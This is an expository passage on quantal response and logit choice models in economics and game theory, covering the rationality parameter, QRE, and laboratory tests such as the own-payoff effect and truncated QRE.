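# Quantal Response Models and Noisy Agents That Predict Their Own Choices

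## Logit choice and the rationality parameter

Quantal response models describe how an agent chooses from a list of options when it usually, but not always, takes the best one. They assume only that better options are more likely to be chosen and that errors become rarer as the agent loses more value by making them, whereas textbook theory holds that someone who knows what each option is worth always takes the most valuable one. The word "quantal" is used in fields where the outcome is a category rather than an amount. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, lists migration, voting and mortality in drug tests among the older examples, and occupation, family size and mode of travel among those that attracted economists. Economists apply the models to commuters, shoppers and players in laboratory games. AI researchers apply the same mathematics to people whose goals a machine must infer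 from their behaviour, and sometimes to the machines themselves.

The most common version is logit choice. Take an agent that knows the expected utility u of each of its options, meaning the average value to the agent of whatever the option leads to. Under logit choice it picks option i with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda u_j}}$$

where the sum runs over everything on the menu. The number λ is the rationality parameter. At λ = 0 every exponential equals 1 and the agent picks uniformly at random. As λ grows without limit, the best option takes all the probability. Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for another cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

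$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}=\lambda\,(u_a-u_b)$$

So the log-odds between two options equal λ times the difference in their utilities. Nothing else on the menu enters.

Suppose one option is worth 2 more than the only alternative. At λ = 0 the agent takes the better option half the time. At λ = 1 the log-odds are 2 and the probability is 0.88; at λ = 3 they are 6 and the probability is 0.998. Other gaps give other figures:

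| Utility difference | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.993 | above 0.999 |

In the middle column, an agent with λ = 1 errs 45% of the time when the error lowers its payoff by 0.2 and less than 1% of the time when it lowers its payoff by 5. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) plots the same relation as an S-shaped curve that passes through one half where the options are equally good. With λ = 0.2 the curve rises gradually over a wide range of payoff differences, and with λ = 2 it is close to a step.

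The psychologist Duncan Luce's ratio rule is simpler than the exponential form. It makes each option's probability its share of the total value, so options worth 3 and 1 get 75% and 25%. Goeree and colleagues point out two problems with this rule. It doesn't work with negative payoffs, and adding a constant to every payoff changes the probabilities. Adding 10 to both options lowers the 75% to 54%, though the agent has as much at stake as before. Exponentials avoid both problems, but they introduce an important sensitivity to the units of utility that the ratio rule does not have.

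### Where the noise comes from

Psychologists arrived at logit choice first, through experiments that asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. The answers depended on the difference in intensity, with some randomness when the difference was small. In 1927 Louis Thurstone explained this by supposing that each stimulus produces a fluctuating impression, and that the subject reports whichever impression is larger. Luce, in 1959, started instead from a rule about the choices themselves: the relative odds of two options should stay the same whatever else is on offer. This condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, leads to logit when each option's weight is written as an exponential. Thurstone assumed that the fluctuations follow a bell curve, and for pairs of stimuli his predictions are almost indistinguishable from Luce's. In *The Relationship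 between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) showed that the match becomes exact for menus of any size if the fluctuations instead follow a lopsided curve, the double exponential distribution. Some other distributions also give an exact match for pairs, but only the double exponential does once an experiment includes triples as well.

Economists adopted the mathematics but interpreted it as a random utility model, in which the value of each option fluctuates and the agent always chooses the option with the highest value at that moment. McFadden observed that the model is formally the same whether one person draws a new utility function for each choice or an experimenter draws a new person, with fixed tastes, from a varied population. Nobody behaves irrationally under the second interpretation, which made the model respectable to economists. He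 later wrote in Access Magazine that attributes such as cost set a tipping point in the distribution of tastes, where people switch from one alternative to another. If 88 of 100 commuters take the train, all 100 may be choosing consistently, so a logit curve that fits the group is not evidence that any individual is noisy. The logit form again requires the shocks to utility to follow the double exponential distribution (McFadden calls it Weibull, and most later authors call it Gumbel or extreme value).

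A third account keeps the utilities fixed and puts a price on precision. Taking care to carry out the intended choice costs something, so the agent tolerates some errors because avoiding them would cost more than they do. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, attribute this assumption to van Damme (1991) and to Mattsson and Weibull (2002). The agent chooses its probabilities p to maximise

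$$\sum_i p_i u_i-\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

The first term is expected utility. The second is an effort penalty based on entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The penalty is lowest when the agent picks all options with equal probability. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives the logit formula. In the earlier example, with a gap of 2 and λ = 1, going from 88% reliability to complete reliability would add 0.24 to expected utility but 0.37 to the effort penalty, so the agent does better to stay at 88%. Other penalty functions produce other noisy choice rules.

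Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, drop the assumption that the agent knows what its options are worth. Their agent starts with prior beliefs and can investigate before choosing, in whatever way it likes, at a cost proportional to the uncertainty it removes. One can picture a fee for each yes-or-no question. The agent asks the questions worth asking and then takes the option that looks best. To an observer who knows the true payoffs, the resulting choices follow

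$$P(i)=\frac{P^0_i\,e^{u_i/\kappa}}{\sum_j P^0_j\,e^{u_j/\kappa}}$$

Here κ is the cost of a unit of information, and P⁰ is the probability of choosing each option, averaged over everything the agent thought possible beforehand. If the options look alike in advance, the P⁰ terms are equal and cancel, leaving ordinary logit with λ = 1/κ. (Matějka and McKay write λ for the cost itself, so a large λ in their paper means a noisy agent.) They argue for their derivation partly on the grounds that they see no clear economic or psychological reason why shocks to utility should follow the extreme value distribution, as the random utility derivation of logit assumes. Their own derivation doesn't need that assumption, but it depends just as heavily on the entropy measure of cost.

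Matějka and McKay also note a connection to physics, where the same exponential formula gives the probability that a system in thermal equilibrium is in a given state. This is why AI researchers call an agent that follows logit choice "Boltzmann-rational". Utility takes the place of negative energy, and the rationality parameter, usually written β, takes the place of inverse temperature. When an agent happens to choose an option that looks worse, the formula is consistent with both a mistake and the option being the best one at that moment.

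### Rationality and the scale of utility

In the logit formula, λ always multiplies u, so choices reveal only their product. An agent with λ = 3 that values one option 2 units above another takes the better option 99.8% of the time, and so does an agent with λ = 1 that values it 6 units above. The first agent is more rational and the second cares more about the outcome, but no amount of choice data from this menu can tell them apart. Enlarging the menu doesn't help, because multiplying every utility by a constant and dividing λ by the same constant leaves every choice probability on every menu unchanged.

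Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, call this feature problematic because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, but it changes the predictions of logit choice unless λ changes to compensate. Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that the model still makes sense if people really do behave differently when the payoffs are bigger.

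Laboratory experimenters usually fix the unit of utility by assuming that money stands for utility. The value of λ then depends on the unit of money, so a λ of 1 with payoffs in dollars is equivalent to a λ of 0.01 with payoffs in cents. Estimates from two experiments are comparable only if a dollar mattered equally to both groups of subjects. A student who is short of cash and a professor who has little interest in the money may get different values of λ even if they reason equally well.

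An experiment that changes the stakes by a known factor could distinguish an agent with a fixed λ from one with a fixed capacity for information. If λ is fixed, doubling all the payoffs doubles the log-odds, so an agent that was right 88% of the time becomes right 98% of the time. Matějka and McKay's agent behaves this way because it studies harder when more is at stake. For this agent, raising the payoffs has the same effect on choices as reducing the penalty on each unit of information. An older version of the attention model limits how much information the agent can process instead of penalizing each unit. Doubling the payoffs then leaves the best use of that capacity unchanged, so the agent is still right 88% of the time, and anyone fitting a logit curve would report that λ had halved. The experiment still could not separate the effect of the agent's carefulness on the original log-odds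 from the effect of how much it cared about the outcome.

### Duplicate options

Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection to Luce's rule in 1960. A traveller is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half the time. The company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one, and the traveller does not care about colour. Logit gives each option a probability of 1/3, so the train's share drops from 1/2 to 1/3. The intuitive answer is 1/2 for the train and 1/4 for each bus.

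Listing an option n times has the same effect as raising its utility by (ln n)/λ, because its exponential then appears n times in the numerator. The earlier agent with λ = 1 and a utility gap of 2 picks the worse option 12% of the time. If the menu contains eight copies of that option, the agent picks one of them 52% of the time. At λ = 3 with the same gap, it takes 404 copies for the agent to pick the worse option more than half the time. Noisier agents are therefore much more sensitive to how the menu is divided, and the modeller often has to decide, with little guidance, whether two slightly different actions count as one option or two.

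In McFadden's version of the example, the options are a pony and two bicycles of different colours. People who prefer the pony mostly do so because they like animals more than machines, so they would still prefer it if a second bicycle were added. Logit cannot represent this because it gives each option an independent shock, so the second bicycle gets a separate chance of a high draw. Models that let similar options share their shocks avoid the problem, but McFadden found them impractical to compute with more than about four options. Duplication does not cause this problem when every option is copied the same number of times. Yellott compared a choice between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk with a choice between k identical servings of each. Logit gives the same total probability of choosing coffee in both cases, and it is the only model of Thurstone's type that does so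 for every k. This partly answers the complaint that the double exponential has no justification.

The attention account avoids Debreu's objection. An agent that knows in advance that two buses are equally fast gains nothing by telling them apart, and Matějka and McKay prove that it treats them as a single option. This result depends on the agent's prior knowledge. In their numerical example, the train is worth 1/2 for certain, and each bus is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the buses' speeds always match, the agent takes a bus with probability 1/2. If their speeds always differ, the agent puts all its attention into finding the fast bus and never takes the train.

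In the same model, adding an option can make the agent more likely to choose one that was already available. Suppose option A pays 1 in a rare state of the world and nothing otherwise, while option B always pays 1/2. If the state is rare enough, investigating is not worth the effort and the agent always takes B. Now add an option C with a large payoff in the common state and an equally large loss in the rare one. Finding out the state becomes worthwhile, and an agent that believes it is in the rare state is better off taking A. Adding C therefore raises the probability of A from zero, which Matějka and McKay point out cannot happen in any random utility model. The different accounts of noise all give logit on a fixed menu of options that look alike beforehand, but they can make different predictions when the menu changes.

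### Whose noise λ measures

So far λ has described how noisily an agent actually chooses. An agent dealing with other noisy agents also needs an estimate of how noisily they choose, and this second number need not match the first. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a model by Stahl and Wilson (1994) that separates the two. Some players choose at random. A second group responds to random play, with its own rationality parameter. A third group responds to what it believes the others will do. It has two parameters, one for its own noise and one for the noise it attributes to the players it responds to. The model allows this belief to be wrong, whereas quantal response equilibrium, the most widely used theory of noisy players, requires everyone's expectations about everyone else to be correct.

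The third use of λ is to describe the noise an agent expects in its own later choices. This matters whenever a choice now leads to another choice later, because the value of reaching the later menu depends on what the agent will do there. Suppose the later menu holds options worth 2 and 0, the agent's errors are plain mistakes, and its actual λ there is 1, whatever it expects. It will get 1.76 on average from the menu. If it expects to choose with λ = 3, it values the menu at 1.995 and will turn down a certain 1.9 to get there, losing 0.14 on average. If it expects to pick at random, it values the menu at 1 and will accept a certain 1.1 instead, losing 0.66 on average.

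## How noisy players predict each other

When two noisy players face each other, the value of an option to the first depends on what the second will probably do, which in turn depends on what the second expects of the first. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) resolves this circularity by requiring every player's expectations to be correct.

Their quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a fixed point, meaning a set of probabilities that a calculation returns unchanged. The calculation starts with beliefs: a probability for every move that every player might make. The beliefs give each option an expected payoff, and the payoffs give choice probabilities. If these equal the beliefs, the players are in QRE. With logit choice the condition is

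$$P_i(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda u_i(a,P_{-i})}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u_i(b,P_{-i})}}$$

for every player i and every move a, where the expected payoff u depends on P₋ᵢ, the choice probabilities of the other players. The unknown probabilities appear on both sides, so analysts usually solve the equations numerically. Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, has the same circular form, but its players give probability only to moves that are best against what the others do.

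Every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one QRE. Logit choices change continuously with beliefs, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a point where players' choices match the beliefs that produced them. As λ grows, logit QREs approach Nash equilibria, though some Nash equilibria may not be approached by any logit QRE. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost every game, starting from random play at λ = 0 and following the logit equilibrium as λ rises leads to a single Nash equilibrium.

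A game from the primer by Goeree and colleagues shows how this selection works. Two people each choose high or low effort, and both benefit according to the lower of the two efforts. If the other person chooses high effort with probability p, high effort yields p − 0.4 more than low effort. Both choosing high effort is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing low effort. At λ = 0 each person chooses high effort half the time, which gives high effort an advantage of 0.1, so as λ rises the path leads to both choosing high effort. If high effort reduces a player's payoff more, so that its advantage is p − 0.6, the path leads to both choosing low effort, even though both choosing high effort is still a Nash equilibrium.

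### A worked example

In ordinary matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The version below gives the Row player an unusually large prize for one of the matches. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left a tenth of the time. Each of Row's moves then has an expected payoff of 0.9 and each of Column's has 0.5, so neither player can gain by changing. The size of Row's prize affects only Column's behaviour. If the prize were cut from 9 to 4, Column would play Left a fifth of the time, but Row would still play Up half the time, because that is what keeps Column indifferent, and Column's payoffs have not changed.

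With λ = 1, players who expect these probabilities no longer choose with them. An indifferent logit player chooses each option half the time, so a Column player who expects Up half the time plays Left half the time instead of a tenth. Up is then worth 4.5 to Row and Down 0.5, so Row plays Up 98% of the time. Column responds by cutting Left to 28%. That makes Up less attractive, so Row cuts it to 85%, and Left recovers to 33%. The swings get smaller until the probabilities settle at 89% for Up and 31% for Left. Up is then worth 2.13 more than Down to Row, and Right is worth 0.79 more than Left to Column. With these differences, the players choose Up and Left with the same probabilities again.

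So Row's own payoff now changes Row's own behaviour. In the Nash equilibrium, Column plays Right 90% of the time without having any reason to prefer it. A logit player chooses Right more than half the time only if Right pays more, and it pays more only if Row plays Up more than half the time. The effect is largest at moderate levels of noise:

| λ | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
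| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

None of this explains how the players come to have correct beliefs. In *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, Liu and Maccheroni (2023) worked out what players could conclude by reasoning alone if the payoffs and the distribution of the noise were common knowledge. In this same game with λ = 5, they could conclude almost nothing, since the reasoning allows each move to have a probability close to zero. With λ = 1, the same reasoning narrows the probabilities to 0.89 and 0.31, because noisier players react less to their beliefs and so are easier to predict. Less noisy players would need another source for their beliefs, such as experience. Experimenters usually provide it by having people play the game many times against changing opponents.

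### The own-payoff effect in experiments

Jack Ochs published an experiment in 1995 that used this game with Row's large prize set at 1, 4 or 9. Sixteen people played each version for 56 to 64 rounds, keeping the same role and facing randomly chosen opponents (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002, *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*). Row players chose Up more often when the prize for it was larger. Economists call this the own-payoff effect, and Nash equilibrium rules it out.

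QRE predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber later ran the version with a prize of 9 at Caltech, paying 90 cents for the large prize and 10 cents for the others. In the six sessions that Goeree and colleagues tabulate, Row played Up 64% of the time on average, with a range of 61% to 68%, and Column played Left 23% of the time, with a range of 11% to 32%. In a logit QRE where Column plays Left 23% of the time, Row plays Up 88% of the time, so the Row players responded to their large prize much less than the model predicts.

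Goeree and colleagues attributed the gap to risk aversion. They replaced each money payoff x with a utility of x^(1 − r) and estimated r along with the noise. Their estimates of r from three sets of experiments were 0.42, 0.44 and 0.43, while the estimates of λ varied widely. With r = 0.43, a payoff of 9 is worth only 3.5 times a payoff of 1, which brings the predictions close to the data.

Adding a parameter usually improves a fit, so Goeree and colleagues also designed a game to test risk aversion separately. Each player chose between a safe move that paid 160 or 200 cents and a risky one that paid 10 or 370. They proved that if the players are risk-neutral, any QRE has Column taking the risky move at least half the time. Column players took it 35% of the time and favoured the safe move in all six sessions. The same people also chose between pairs of lotteries with no opponent involved,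 and those choices gave an estimate of r = 0.31. This is good evidence that risk aversion mattered in that game, but weaker evidence that it mattered for Ochs's subjects, whom he paid in lottery tickets to remove risk aversion. Goeree and colleagues conclude from their estimate of r = 0.42 that the lottery tickets did not work, but the estimate could also reflect some other flaw in the model.

*Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy 2016) reanalyses Ochs's data and shows how fragile estimates of λ can be even within one experiment. In the version with a prize of 4, the share of Up choices rose from 53% in the first 16 rounds to 57% and then 61% in the next two blocks, and fell to 46% in the last four rounds. For those last rounds, the traditional estimation method returned a λ in the millions or close to it, which is effectively perfect rationality, while a faster method returned zero, which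 is pure randomness. The traditional method selects the equilibrium closest to the data, which was the Nash equilibrium. The faster method's estimate is based on whether players favoured the better option given their opponents' observed behaviour, and in those four rounds neither the Row players nor the Column players did.

### How small errors compound

In matching pennies, the players' reactions limit each other. If Row plays Up too often, Column plays Left less often. In other games, one player's errors make it profitable for the other to deviate in the same direction. The best-known example is the traveler's dilemma. Two players each claim an amount, say between 80 and 200 cents. If the claims are equal, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, plus a bonus R for the lower claimant and minus a penalty R for the higher. Whenever the other player claims more than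 80, a player earns more by claiming slightly less than the other, so in the only Nash equilibrium both claim 80, whether R is 5 cents or 50.

Noise changes this. Raising a claim by a cent gains a cent if the other player's claim is higher still, and loses 2R if it moves the player from just below the other's claim to just above it. Let F(x) be the probability that the other player claims less than x, and f(x) the probability density at x. Then a higher claim is worth making as long as

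$$1-F(x)>2R\,f(x)$$

With R = 5, λ = 0.1 and payoffs in cents, a player who is sure that the other will claim 80 gets 80 by matching it and 75 by claiming anything more. Because all higher claims pay the same, this player's claims spread almost evenly over the whole range and average about 140. If the other player foresees this, their best claim is 190, and their noisy claims average about 169. In the QRE, where both players predict each other correctly, the average is about 181. Completely random claims average 140, so noise without prediction could not produce this result. With R = 50 and the same λ, the QRE average is about 98.

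Capra, Goeree and colleagues (1999) tested the game in the laboratory in *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?*. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) are generally sceptical of how economists evaluate QRE, but they credit this experiment with showing that a single error distribution can account for how behaviour changed between treatments.

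The primer by Goeree and colleagues reports a harder test that applies the λ estimated from the 1999 experiment to a different game. Two firms choose prices between 60 and 160. The lower-priced firm sells one unit, while the higher-priced firm has to match the lower price and sells only a fraction of a unit. As in the traveler's dilemma, each firm wants to undercut the other slightly, and the only Nash equilibrium is a price of 60. When the higher-priced firm sold 0.2 units, prices averaged 68, and QRE predicted 78. When it sold 0.8 units, prices averaged 121, and QRE predicted 128. Both predictions are somewhat too high, but they use no parameter fitted to the price data. The average of 121 is also above 110, the midpoint of the price range, so mixing Nash play with random errors could not explain it.

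### Whether QRE can fit anything

Haile and colleagues asked how strongly a good fit supports QRE. In its general form, QRE is a random utility model whose payoff disturbances can follow any distribution with a mean of zero, not only the one that produces logit. Haile and colleagues proved that an analyst who can choose the distribution freely can make QRE match any behaviour in any game, provided every move has some chance of being played.

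In the worked example, suppose Column plays Left 31% of the time, which makes Up worth 2.1 more than Down, but Row still plays Down 90% of the time. This can happen if Up has no disturbance and the disturbance to Down is +3 with probability 0.9 and −27 with probability 0.1. This disturbance averages zero, and Row prefers Down whenever it is +3, which is 90% of the time.

Requiring the disturbances to have the same distribution does not solve the problem if they can be correlated. Imagine a dial numbered from 0 to 12 with two hands, the second always one hour ahead of the first. Each hand is equally likely to point anywhere, but the second shows the higher number eleven-twelfths of the time. If the hands represent the disturbances to Up and Down, and an hour is worth slightly more than 2.1, Row takes the worse option eleven times out of twelve. This result undermines the practice of treating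 a close fit in a single game as evidence for QRE without first restricting the noise. Haile and colleagues say it is not a criticism of QRE itself.

In reply, Goeree and colleagues point out that practically every application assumes independent and identically distributed disturbances. Neither option then has a built-in advantage, so the better one always gets at least half the probability. In the worked example, the probability of Up cannot fall below one half, because Column would then favour Left, and Row would respond by favouring Up. With Up above one half, Column favours Right, so Left stays below one half. Left also cannot fall below 0.1, because Row would then favour Down. These limits rule out four-fifths of the possible combinations of Up and Left, whatever the shape of the noise. The six Caltech sessions all fall in the remaining fifth. Assuming the logit form and a common λ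 as well reduces the possibilities to a single curve.

The restriction is much weaker in some other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a higher payoff, independent and identical disturbances imply only that people cooperate less than half the time. Goeree and colleagues concede that this is a weak test.

They also proposed regular QRE, which drops the disturbances and puts four conditions on the response function directly. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, and the probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs. Raising one option's payoff while holding the others fixed must make that option more likely, and better options must be chosen more often than worse ones. Haile and colleagues agree that these conditions make the theory testable, but note that the last one can fail under reasonable assumptions, for example when some options resemble each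 other, like the red and blue buses.

Haile and colleagues favour comparing several games while limiting how much the noise can change between them. One example is the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone in a group gains 0.8 if at least one person volunteers, and each volunteer pays 0.2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, people in larger groups volunteer so much less that the chance of getting no volunteer rises from 12.5% in a group of three to 22% in a group of twelve. In a laboratory experiment with these payoffs, that chance fell steadily over the same range of group sizes. QRE with a fixed λ agrees with the experiment for large groups, because noise keeps each person's chance of volunteering above about 10%, and with enough people someone almost certainly will. Goeree and colleagues note that no finite λ could have fitted the opposite pattern.

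### Tests that do not assume logit

Recent tests also compare games, but without assuming the logit formula. In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016) used inequalities that QRE choices must satisfy across games if the error distribution stays the same, whatever its shape. In data from a series of matching pennies games, they rejected QRE for the pooled group, but for fewer than half of the individuals. Their test still treated money payoffs as utility.

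Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, dropped that assumption too. They had 100 participants at the University of Vienna each play 200 matching pennies games, changing one of each player's payoffs from game to game and keeping the rest fixed. With this much variation, they could estimate both the utility function and the error distribution from the data. If behaviour follows QRE, the same two functions should fit both games with middling payoffs and games with more extreme ones, and their test checks whether they do.

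The own-payoff effect was strong for both players. Under the usual assumptions of logit errors and risk-neutral players, Hoelzemann and colleagues rejected noisy best response for 70% of participants. Relaxing either assumption reduced this to about 50%, and relaxing both reduced it to 30%. Even 30% may be too high, because in simulations with only 200 choices the test rejected true QRE behaviour somewhat too often. The researchers rejected QRE for the participants as a group under every set of assumptions. But with 10,000 choices per role, a test can detect very small departures from QRE, and the versions with a flexible error distribution achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement in fit over random guessing.

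So the basic idea of noisy best response held up much better than the logit formula. Participants made more small errors and more very large ones than a logistic curve predicts, and fewer in between. A population of logit players with different values of λ could produce a pattern like this. Participants also favoured whichever move was at the top of the screen, as if it were worth about €3 more. This bias contradicts the assumption behind the reply to Haile and colleagues, that identical disturbances give no option an advantage. Hoelzemann and colleagues could still test QRE because they assumed only that the error distribution, including the bias, stays the same from game to game.

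Their results also cast some doubt on the earlier explanation of the weak own-payoff effect. When they let the error distribution take any shape, they found that participants looked risk-neutral for payoffs up to about €40, and a curved utility function fitted hardly better than a straight line. When they assumed logit errors instead, they strongly rejected the straight line. Some of the risk aversion in earlier estimates may therefore come from assuming logit errors, although this would not explain the cautious choices people made between lotteries.

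In *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023, revised May 2026) point out that people sometimes play close to Nash equilibrium in one game and far from it in a strategically similar one, which is hard to explain if the error distribution is held fixed across games. They add a bonus to the utility of moves that attract attention. This makes the model more flexible, so it could bring back the original objection unless the analyst decides in advance which moves get the bonus. One way they offer to do this is to use the payoffs to identify moves that players are unlikely to regret. They find this method mostly consistent with results from several older experiments.

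The other assumption in QRE is that each player, despite making noisy choices, has a single, correct belief about the opponent. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2020) examined this by asking people several times what they expected their opponents to do in the same game, without feedback in between. The large majority gave varying answers, and Friedman and Ward argue that neither learning nor measurement error can explain this variation. They found that noise in beliefs and noise in actions both helped explain what people did, and that behaviour systematically violated some of the conditions behind QRE.

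## When rationality differs or is misjudged

QRE assumes that every player knows exactly how noisy the others are. This is a strong assumption for people who play a game once against strangers, and the varying beliefs that Friedman and Ward recorded suggest that it is often false. Without it, the λ that describes a player's own choices can differ from the λ that the player attributes to the opponent.

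Suppose the opponent has two options and values one of them 2 more than the other, whatever anyone else does. The player can choose a safe move worth 9, or a trusting move worth 10 if the opponent takes the better option and 0 otherwise. If the opponent's λ is 2, the opponent takes the better option 98% of the time, so the trusting move is worth 9.82 on average. A player who thinks the opponent's λ is only 0.5 expects the better option 73% of the time and values the trusting move at 7.31.

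| Player's own λ | Chance of trusting if the player puts the opponent's λ at 2 (correct) | Chance of trusting if the player puts it at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 56% | 38% |
| 3 | 92% | 0.6% |

The mistake lowers the more rational player's payoff more. When the player's own λ is 3, the average payoff falls from 9.76 to 9.01. When λ is 0.3, it falls only from 9.46 to 9.31, because a less rational player's choices depend less on beliefs, including wrong ones.

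Choices in this one game cannot separate a player's own λ from their estimate of the opponent's λ. A player with a λ of 0.3 and a correct estimate trusts 56% of the time. A player with a λ of 3 who estimates the opponent's at 1.145 also trusts 56% of the time, because that estimate makes the two moves look almost equally good. If the safe payment were cut to 8, the noisy player would trust 63% of the time and the misinformed player 96%. An analyst therefore needs choices from several games to estimate both numbers.

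Weizsäcker (2003), in *Ignoring the rationality of others*, estimated both numbers from three sets of experimental data. He used two variants of QRE in which a player can be wrong about the opponent's behaviour, and let both numbers vary between subjects. On average, the subjects played as if they significantly underestimated their opponents' rationality. The estimates come from choices alone, so they don't establish that the subjects actually believed this. Someone who thinks highly of the opponent but doesn't work through the opponent's payoffs would make much the same choices as someone who thinks the opponent is careless.

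People can also adjust their estimate of an opponent's rationality when they have information about the opponent. Rampal (2020), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, studied experienced players of turn-based games in which good play requires reasoning backwards from the last move. These players exploited inexperienced opponents' weakness at such reasoning, both when Rampal told them that the opponent was inexperienced and when they had to infer it from the opponent's earlier moves.

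### Players who cannot imagine better players

Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, built a general model that covers many assumptions about what players believe. Each player has a λ drawn from some distribution. Everyone knows how a player with any given λ would behave, but people may disagree about how common each λ is. A player's belief that the opponent will make move j is then an average over the possible values of λ:

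$$\hat\sigma_j=\int_0^\infty p_j(\lambda)\,\hat f(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

Here p_j(λ) is the probability that an opponent with that λ chooses j, and f̂ is the player's belief about the distribution of λ. The player calculates expected payoffs from these beliefs and responds with logit choice. The result is still a kind of equilibrium, because players correctly predict how opponents with each value of λ behave and can be wrong only about how λ is distributed.

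This model is too flexible to test until the analyst restricts f̂. If f̂ is always the true distribution, the model becomes heterogeneous QRE, in which players have different values of λ but correct beliefs about how those values are distributed. If everyone also has the same λ, it reduces to ordinary QRE. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber had earlier tried a self-centred version in which each player believes everyone else has the player's own λ.

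The matching pennies game with a prize of 9 shows how self-centred beliefs can lower a player's payoff. If Row has a λ of 3 and Column has a λ of 0.3, Row plays as in the QRE where both have a λ of 3, choosing Up 80% of the time and expecting Left 15% of the time. Column plays as in the QRE where both have a λ of 0.3, choosing Left 46% of the time. Up is then worth 4.1 to Row and Down 0.5, so Row loses about 0.7 per round on average by choosing Down 20% of the time. With the same λ and a correct belief, Row would almost never choose Down.

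Rogers and colleagues were most interested in a version they call truncated QRE, in which each player can imagine other people's λ only up to some limit. The limit is higher for players whose own λ is higher. Players are right about the relative proportions of the λ values below their limit. Suppose a third of the population has a λ of 0, a third has 1 and a third has 2, and nobody can imagine a λ as high as their own. The players with a λ of 1 think that everyone else chooses at random. The players with a λ of 2 think that half the others choose at random and half have a λ of 1. More rational players are therefore also better informed, though in this example even they underestimate how rational their opponents are.

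Rogers and colleagues give three reasons to expect such beliefs. People tend to be overconfident about their relative skill. Working out what more types of opponent would do takes effort and may bring little benefit. Finally, a player who could imagine a more rational player and work out what that player would do would generally want to do the same. This last argument is less convincing for logit players than for players who reason in steps, because a logit player's errors may be slips in carrying out a choice, and knowing what a more rational player would do does not prevent those slips.

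Truncated QRE also connects QRE to its main rival, the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong. In that model, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players choose the best response to level 0, level-2 players choose the best response to the actual mix of levels 0 and 1, and so on. The levels in truncated QRE can have rationality parameters of 0, γ, 2γ, 3γ and so on, with players recognising only the levels below their own. As γ grows without limit, everyone above level 0 stops making errors, and the predictions converge to those of the cognitive hierarchy model in almost every game.

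Hierarchy models assume that players think others reason less deeply than they do, so a good fit is only indirect evidence that players think this. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022) call this assumption critical to applying the models. It lets the modeller solve for each level in turn, starting from the lowest, without looking for a fixed point.

### The experiment of Rogers and colleagues

To compare the models, Rogers and colleagues recruited 74 undergraduates at Caltech and UCLA in 2004. Each student played each of 17 matrix games once, always against a new random opponent, and 25 rounds of a betting game. The researchers adapted twelve of the matrix games from Stahl and Wilson, and four others contained duplicate options. They assumed a uniform distribution of λ for heterogeneous QRE and a Poisson distribution of levels for truncated QRE and the cognitive hierarchy.

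The table gives each model's negative log-likelihood for the matrix games, which measures how improbable the model makes the observed choices, so lower is better. Random choice scores 1329. The best possible score is 1055, which a model would get by predicting the exact frequencies observed in each game.

| Model | Same parameters for every game | Parameters refitted to each game |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1239 | 1103 |
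| QRE | 1192 | 1134 |
| Heterogeneous QRE | 1183 | 1132 |
| Truncated QRE | 1164 | 1093 |

With one set of parameters, QRE achieves half of the possible improvement over random choice, truncated QRE achieves 60%, and the cognitive hierarchy model achieves a third. Truncated QRE's log-likelihood is 28 points higher than QRE's, so the whole data set is about a trillion times more probable under truncated QRE. This difference is far too large to be chance, but averaged over 1,210 choices, it makes each choice only about 2% more probable.

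Letting players differ while keeping their beliefs correct lowers the score by only 9 points. Truncated QRE's further advantage over heterogeneous QRE may come partly from the shape of its distribution of λ, not only from players' low opinions of each other. Its fitted Poisson distribution makes about a fifth of the players choose completely at random and gives a few a very high λ, while heterogeneous QRE's uniform distribution allows neither.

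Individual games give better evidence about beliefs. One of them is a version of matching pennies with two copies of Down and two of Right:

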